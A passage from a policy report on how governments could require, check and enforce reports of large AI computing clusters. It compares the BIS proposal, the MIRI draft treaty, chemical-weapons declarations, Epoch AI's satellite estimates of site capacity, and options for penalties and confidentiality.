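| Unplanned purchase of another cluster, completed on 15 September 2027 | 15 October 2027, if completed purchases count | 10 September 2027 |
| Actual figures for 2027 | No clear duty | 30 March 2028 |

The yearly forecast gives a year's warning of the November stage but only about four months' warning of the March stage. BIS's quarterly notices would make warning times more even. The five-day rule is the most useful addition, because it would give officials notice of a sudden purchase before the buyer could use the machines. Five days is too short for a detailed review but long enough to record the cluster and ask who will use it. Combined with quarterly reports, this advance notice could replace a 14-day notice after each large unplanned addition.

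### What the MIRI draft borrows

Scher and colleagues cite the Convention for several parts of their draft. They mainly borrow the challenge inspection, in which one country requests an inspection of a suspected site in another. They also adapt the Convention's procedure for settling disputes, shortening the time a country has to answer a request for clarification from ten days to five because digital technology changes quickly.

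They cite naval and nuclear treaties as precedents for the register of chips, along with the Convention's rules on former chemical weapons factories, of which governments have declared 97. They don't claim to have modelled the register on the declarations for civilian Schedule 2 plants, but the two are similar enough to test the deadlines they propose against the Schedule 2 system, which has run for almost three decades.

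| | Convention, Schedule 2 | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Amount produced, processed or consumed in a year | Capacity or memory of a set of chips |
| Boundary | Plants in one locality under one operational control | Chips at one location, on a fast network or working together |
| Regular filing | One declaration for the past year and one for the next | Updated register at least every 90 days |
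| Additions | At least five days before extra planned activity begins | At least 14 days before a transfer of chips, which needs approval |
| Routine checks | At most two inspections a year at each site | Continuous monitoring |

The draft is stricter in every row about timing and checks. But it doesn't require a yearly forecast, so the coalition might learn of a very large purchase only two weeks before the chips moved. A forecast would give the coalition time to prepare space and inspectors. It could also help with the yearly limits on chip production that the draft allows, since officials would know how many chips each country expected to install.

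The draft by Scher and colleagues borrows challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention but makes them easier to block. Under the Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. The draft requires the consensus of its Executive Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Once the Council agreed, the inspected country would have 24 hours to grant access, and no country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

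The veto may be the concession needed to get both countries to join. They would also keep their own intelligence services and could share evidence of cheating without an inspection. But the Convention is a precedent for a much stronger right to inspect, and even that right has apparently never led to a challenge inspection. The Convention shows that governments will sign such a clause, which is all that Scher and colleagues claim for precedents in general. It gives little indication of whether they would use one against a major power.

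### How quickly a site can change

Routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention require at least 48 hours' notice and last up to 96 hours. Inspectors can read records, take samples and look at pipes and reaction vessels. Much of what they check is hard to alter in two days, because chemical production needs special equipment and leaves residues.

Large numbers of chips are also hard to move in two days, but if a fibre already runs between two data centres, their operators can easily start or stop joint work by changing the network's settings. A company could disconnect the sites after receiving the notice and show the inspectors two separate clusters, each matching its declaration. This would leave nothing like a chemical residue, though the network's logs might record the link if the company had kept them.

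This weakens any rule that counts only the links in use on the reporting date. Seveso III, which counts quantities "likely to be present", is a better starting point. A compute rule could similarly count sites together when their owners have installed a suitable link and plan to use it for joint training, whether or not it is carrying data that day. Five days' notice would be feasible for unplanned links between two companies, since even a quick connection usually needs a contract first. Two sites with one owner need no contract, so the owner would have to report the link before the first joint job.

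## Checking whether reports are complete

A government can't tell from its own files that a company has failed to report. It needs a second record of the same hardware, made by somebody else, and a person whose job is to compare the two. Nobody made that comparison for the fertiliser in West, Texas. Officials who compare the records can spot a missing report because the site has no filing. An outdated report is harder to notice because the site is on file and only the number is wrong.

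| Evidence | Number of chips | Network link | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales records | Yes, at the time of sale | No | No |
| Grid connection and power use | Rough upper limit | No | Perhaps, from rapid swings in demand |
| Building permits | Indirectly, from planned power | Rarely | No |
| Satellite images | Estimate, from cooling equipment | No | Only whether the site is running |
| Cloud billing | Chips each customer rents | A hint, if one customer rents at several sites | Customer and hours, but not the model |
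| Audit | Yes | Yes | Yes, as far as the logs go back |
| Whistleblower | Whatever that person knows | Same | Same |

The network column is the weakest, although a rule on pooled capacity depends on it. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre if they share an operator or chip owner and are close together, usually within 10 kilometres, but notes that they "may or may not be networked together".

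### What officials could learn from each source

The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* describes a database of chip sales that Epoch AI compiled from financial reports and analysts' estimates, because chipmakers often don't disclose exact sales. A government could demand their invoices instead, then subtract the reported chips from the chips sold to find roughly how many were missing from the reports. Some of the missing chips would belong to holders below the threshold, and others would not be installed yet. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a quarter of a year between sale and use. Officials could use the buyers' names on the invoices to ask particular companies about the rest.

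Electricity companies learn about large sites early. Operators have to state their peak demand when they apply for a grid connection, according to Maksimov's *Information Is Power*, a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. That figure doesn't separate AI chips from other servers. Published figures are even less useful. Maksimov cites a 2024 review of thirteen major AI data-centre operators, which found that only Google disclosed how much electricity its AI hardware used.

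Detailed power measurements could also help show whether a site is training models or answering users' requests. During training, demand can jump or fall in less than a second as the machines switch between computing and saving their progress. Answering requests draws steadier power. But most large sites lack the instruments to record these rapid changes, so grid engineers often work from recordings made nearby.

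Backup diesel generators normally need an air-quality permit, and the application may also include building plans and the owner's name. Epoch AI uses the generators' total capacity as a clue to the site's peak power, but warns that generator capacity is sometimes much lower than peak power, especially at the largest sites. Builders also change their plans. If nobody has filed a report for a large site, its permit is a good reason to ask why, but poor evidence of what is installed there.

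Cloud providers' billing records are the best routine source of information about remote users. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that China has access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents. The estimate puts about one million of these in foreign clouds, so even a complete inventory of the chips inside China would omit them.

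An audit could answer all three questions. The Defense Production Act lets the president inspect a company's records and premises and take sworn testimony, as BIS noted in the Federal Register (2024). Inspectors could count racks, trace cables and read network logs. This is slow, so an agency would probably audit only sites where other records conflict with the filing.

Employees may know about a problem before any inspector does. In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, Chaudhry (2024) asked BIS to set up a confidential channel for workers at AI companies. He wrote for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and was mainly concerned with dangerous models and misleading safety reports. A technician could use the same channel to report that a new data hall had opened, but an agency can't rely on this because it can't know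 whether anyone will come forward.

### How Epoch AI estimates a site's capacity

Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a good test of what outsiders can find out, since Epoch AI has published its evidence building by building. The analysts identify the cooling equipment in satellite images, count the units and measure their fans. They compare these with the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to estimate how much heat each unit can remove. Two formulas then lead from heat to chips:

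IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for servers and other equipment)

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment can draw. Epoch AI's analysts usually infer the type of chip from estimates of which company owned which chips at the time. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the Horinger site has 170 megawatts of IT power and about 112,400 Ascend chips, or roughly 1,500 watts per chip including its share of the other equipment. It puts the chips' combined speed at 1.6 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations per second, equal to 81,000 H100s.

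The analysts also compared the cooling estimate with other equipment on the site. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* gives 286 megawatts for the cooling of four buildings, one of them not yet running, 304 megawatts for the electrical substation and 230 for the backup generators. The substation and generator figures are each within about 20% of the cooling estimate, which is reassuring given that no inspector has been inside the site.

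Images can also show when a building starts operating. Epoch AI concluded that Building 5 was running in August 2026 because the image showed coloured traces of movement from some of its cooling fans. For Building 2, Epoch AI had only a September notice from the local government about a completion filing. It took this to mean that the structure was finished, allowed three months for installing servers, and forecast that the site would reach 104,000 H100-equivalents on 22 December. That is just above the BIS threshold at 16-bit precision, but the date depends on a guess about the installation time.

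On 6 November 2026 Epoch AI cut its estimate of Horinger's capacity by 9%, from 89,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents, mostly because it lowered its power estimate from 184 to 170 megawatts. It cut projected capacity by more, from 168,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, even though projected power rose slightly, so this cut must reflect different assumptions about the chips. For the last planned building, Epoch AI starts from a report that the building can hold 100,000 chips and assumes that Huawei will fill 76% of the space, the reported occupancy rate for the area.

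### How wrong the estimates can be

The real cooling capacity could in theory be half or twice what the model predicts, but where Epoch AI had another figure to compare, the predictions were between 77% and 118% of that figure. Further analysis suggested that 80% of Epoch AI's estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Applying that factor to Horinger gives a range of 58,000 to 113,000 H100-equivalents, if the chip types are right. The whole range is above the BIS threshold at 8-bit precision (50,500 H100s), but the threshold at 16-bit precision (101,000 H100s) falls within it. If the site were in the United States, officials could be fairly confident that it was reportable under the 8-bit reading of the BIS text, but they would be unsure under the 16-bit reading.

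Mistakes about chips can be larger than mistakes about power. Epoch AI cut its estimate for Huawei's Wuhu site by 45% because it replaced most of the Ascend 910C chips in the estimate with other types, including 83,600 H20s, a slower chip that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market. A sales record would have been more useful there than another satellite image.

The analysts can also misidentify cooling equipment. They once mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Using several independent sources reduces this risk. For OpenAI's Abilene site, Epoch AI had six sources, which gave estimates of 139 to 190 megawatts for the total power of each building, and it settled on 147.

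Because of these errors, officials could miss some outdated reports. Suppose a company reported 110,000 H100s but now has 200,000, and officials know which chips it uses. About four out of five estimates would fall between 143,000 and 280,000, well above the reported number. If the company had grown by only 25%, to 137,500, the range would be 98,000 to 193,000, which includes the old figure, so the report would still look plausible. Officials might do better to look for a new building than to measure the whole site again.

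Finding every site is harder than measuring a known one. Epoch AI estimates that its directory covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. It says many sites below 100 megawatts may be missing. At the efficiency of Meta's Los Lunas site, 100 megawatts supports about 114,000 H100-equivalents, so some missing sites could be above the BIS threshold. The directory would be almost no help in enforcing the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents.

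An estimate of a country's total computing capacity could show a government that most of the country's chips were missing from its records, but is too imprecise to show that a tenth were. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two estimates for China, 2.7 million H100-equivalents based on the supply of chips and 2.8 million based on the work they do. The close match may be luck, because the second estimate assumes that 20% of all the chips are working at any moment. The author's full range of 10% to 30% gives totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million.

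### The case for a chip registry

Chaudhry wanted BIS to keep a standing registry of large clusters in the United States, down to the individual chips. Chip makers would report large sales and their buyers. Data centres would report the models and quantities of their chips and update their entries after a significant purchase. Owners would report large resales, and developers would name the hardware they used for a reportable training run.

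Officials would then have several accounts of the same chips. If a manufacturer had sold 60,000 chips to a company that reported 40,000, officials could ask about the other 20,000. The registry would also help when a cluster closed, since the BIS rule text didn't require the owner to say where the chips went. Chaudhry expected this to matter soon, because the largest companies replace their chips quickly and sell the old ones.

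He also proposed that chip sellers verify the chips' locations within a year, using the time a chip takes to answer a signed message. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second is at most 150 kilometres from the sender. This would roughly confirm a chip's address, but not what the chip was doing or which other machines it was working with.

Chaudhry took his single-site definition of a cluster from the executive order, so the registry would have listed two linked sites separately, if at all, and would not have shown their pooled capacity. He suggested in a footnote that 10¹⁹ operations per second might be a better threshold than 10²⁰, because a cluster running at 10¹⁹ could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in roughly three months.

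One objection is the work involved in registering each chip. Abilene alone has about 302,000 B300 chips, and BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours a year did not include this work. Companies of that size presumably already track their chips for accounting and repairs, so the burden would be heavier for smaller holders and for the agency that would have to keep the records accurate.

Companies would also object to the loss of secrecy. Maksimov notes that few publish full figures even for data-centre electricity, because they consider the details proprietary. A list of chips would reveal more to competitors. A database of every large cluster's location, owner and contents would be valuable to spies and saboteurs, so the government would have to protect it as carefully as companies protect their models.

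These objections are strongest against recording every serial number centrally. BIS could have kept the number and type of chips at each site, together with the manufacturers' sales records, and left the serial numbers with the owners for auditors to inspect. Officials would not be able to follow one chip through several sales, but they could still compare totals. That seems reasonable for a threshold of 100,000 H100s, but it would not work for a limit of 16, where a single server matters.

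### Penalties

Under the Defense Production Act, a court can punish only someone who "willfully" fails to do what a rule requires, according to the text on govinfo. A company that honestly believed its fibre link wasn't "data center networking" would probably not have committed a crime by not reporting. The unclear wording of the BIS proposal would therefore have weakened the penalties as well as the data. Mayer Brown also lists compulsory process, a formal legal demand for the information, which BIS would probably have used first.

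The EU AI Act is much harsher. Article 101 lets the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, even for violations that were only negligent. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. But the Commission couldn't fine a company just for failing to report its chips.

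| | BIS proposal | EU AI Act | H.R. 9183 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Never final | In force | Bill, not enacted |
| When a penalty is possible | Wilful failure | Intentional or negligent breach | No report within six months of the due date |
| Maximum | $10,000, a year in prison, or both | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No amount in the bill |
| Publication | Confidential | List of models with systemic risk | Public, except confidential commercial information |

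Of the three, H.R. 9183 gives operators the most time to comply. Broadband Breakfast reports that the EPA would first ask the operator to correct the problem. If no report arrived within six months of the due date, the agency could impose a penalty based on the facility's size and the length of the delay.

Six months may be acceptable for a yearly environmental report but is too long for computing capacity. If annual figures were due two months after the year ended and arrived six months late, the figures on file would be 20 months old when the new ones arrived. A holder whose capacity grew 2.5 times a year would by then have about 4.6 times the capacity on file. A compute rule could still copy the EPA formula, because a penalty that grows with size and delay would matter more to a large company than $10,000, but the penalty would have to start within weeks.

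### Confidential or public filings

BIS officials would have had a personal reason to keep the agency's promise of confidentiality. In PocketLaw's copy of the Defense Production Act, the maximum penalty for wilfully disclosing protected information is the same as for wilfully failing to report. H.R. 9183 would instead have the EPA publish the reports, leaving out confidential commercial information.

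Companies have a good case for confidentiality when a rule requires them to report on customers and future plans. If BIS published its six-month notices, companies might describe their plans as vaguely as the rule allowed, and officials would get worse information.

The argument for publishing the government's figures is that outsiders can find mistakes and judge whether the figures are credible. Maksimov compares data centres with the oil industry in 1973, when the US government relied on voluntarily reported figures and many people doubted that the oil shortage was real. Congress responded by giving federal agencies the power to collect and publish energy data. For data centres, Maksimov recommends mandatory reports, with the Energy Information Administration anonymising and combining the data before publishing them.

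Combining reports protects companies less when few companies report, and BIS expected at most 15 to do so. If three companies held nearly all the capacity in a published total, each could subtract its own share and learn a good deal about the other two. National totals would be safer to publish than regional ones.

The location and rough size of many large sites are already public. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* listed 86 sites in September 2026. A government could publish the name of each site that had filed and the date of its latest filing, while keeping its chips, customers and plans confidential. Researchers could then point out missing sites without seeing any site's figures. Publishing the list would confirm that each site exceeded the threshold, but that is already clear for a site as large as Abilene.

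### A checklist for one filing

An official can check the arithmetic in a filing against the manufacturer's data sheet, but has to ask the company the remaining questions. The last of these can be hard to answer from outside, even for a well-studied site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a Chinese site with 123,000 H100-equivalents whose chips ByteDance "possibly" owns and uses. The last column below shows how the company with the four-stage site might answer in its notice of 15 April 2028 if it had no further plans.

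| Item | Question | Example answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Is the figure a speed, a total number of operations or a power rating? | 1.98 × 10²⁰ operations per second, from 200,000 H100s |
| Precision | Which number format does it assume, and does it leave out sparsity? | 16-bit, without sparsity; 3.96 × 10²⁰ at 8-bit |
| Boundary | Which buildings and machines does it include? | All four stages, on one network |
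| Date | On which day did the site have this capacity? | 31 March 2028 |
| Planned additions | What will the holder add or remove, and when? | Nothing before 15 October 2028 |
| Links to other sites | Which other sites can these machines work with? | None installed or planned |
| Responsible filer | Who owns, runs and rents the machines, and who answers for the report? | The company owns and runs them, has no tenants and answers for the report |
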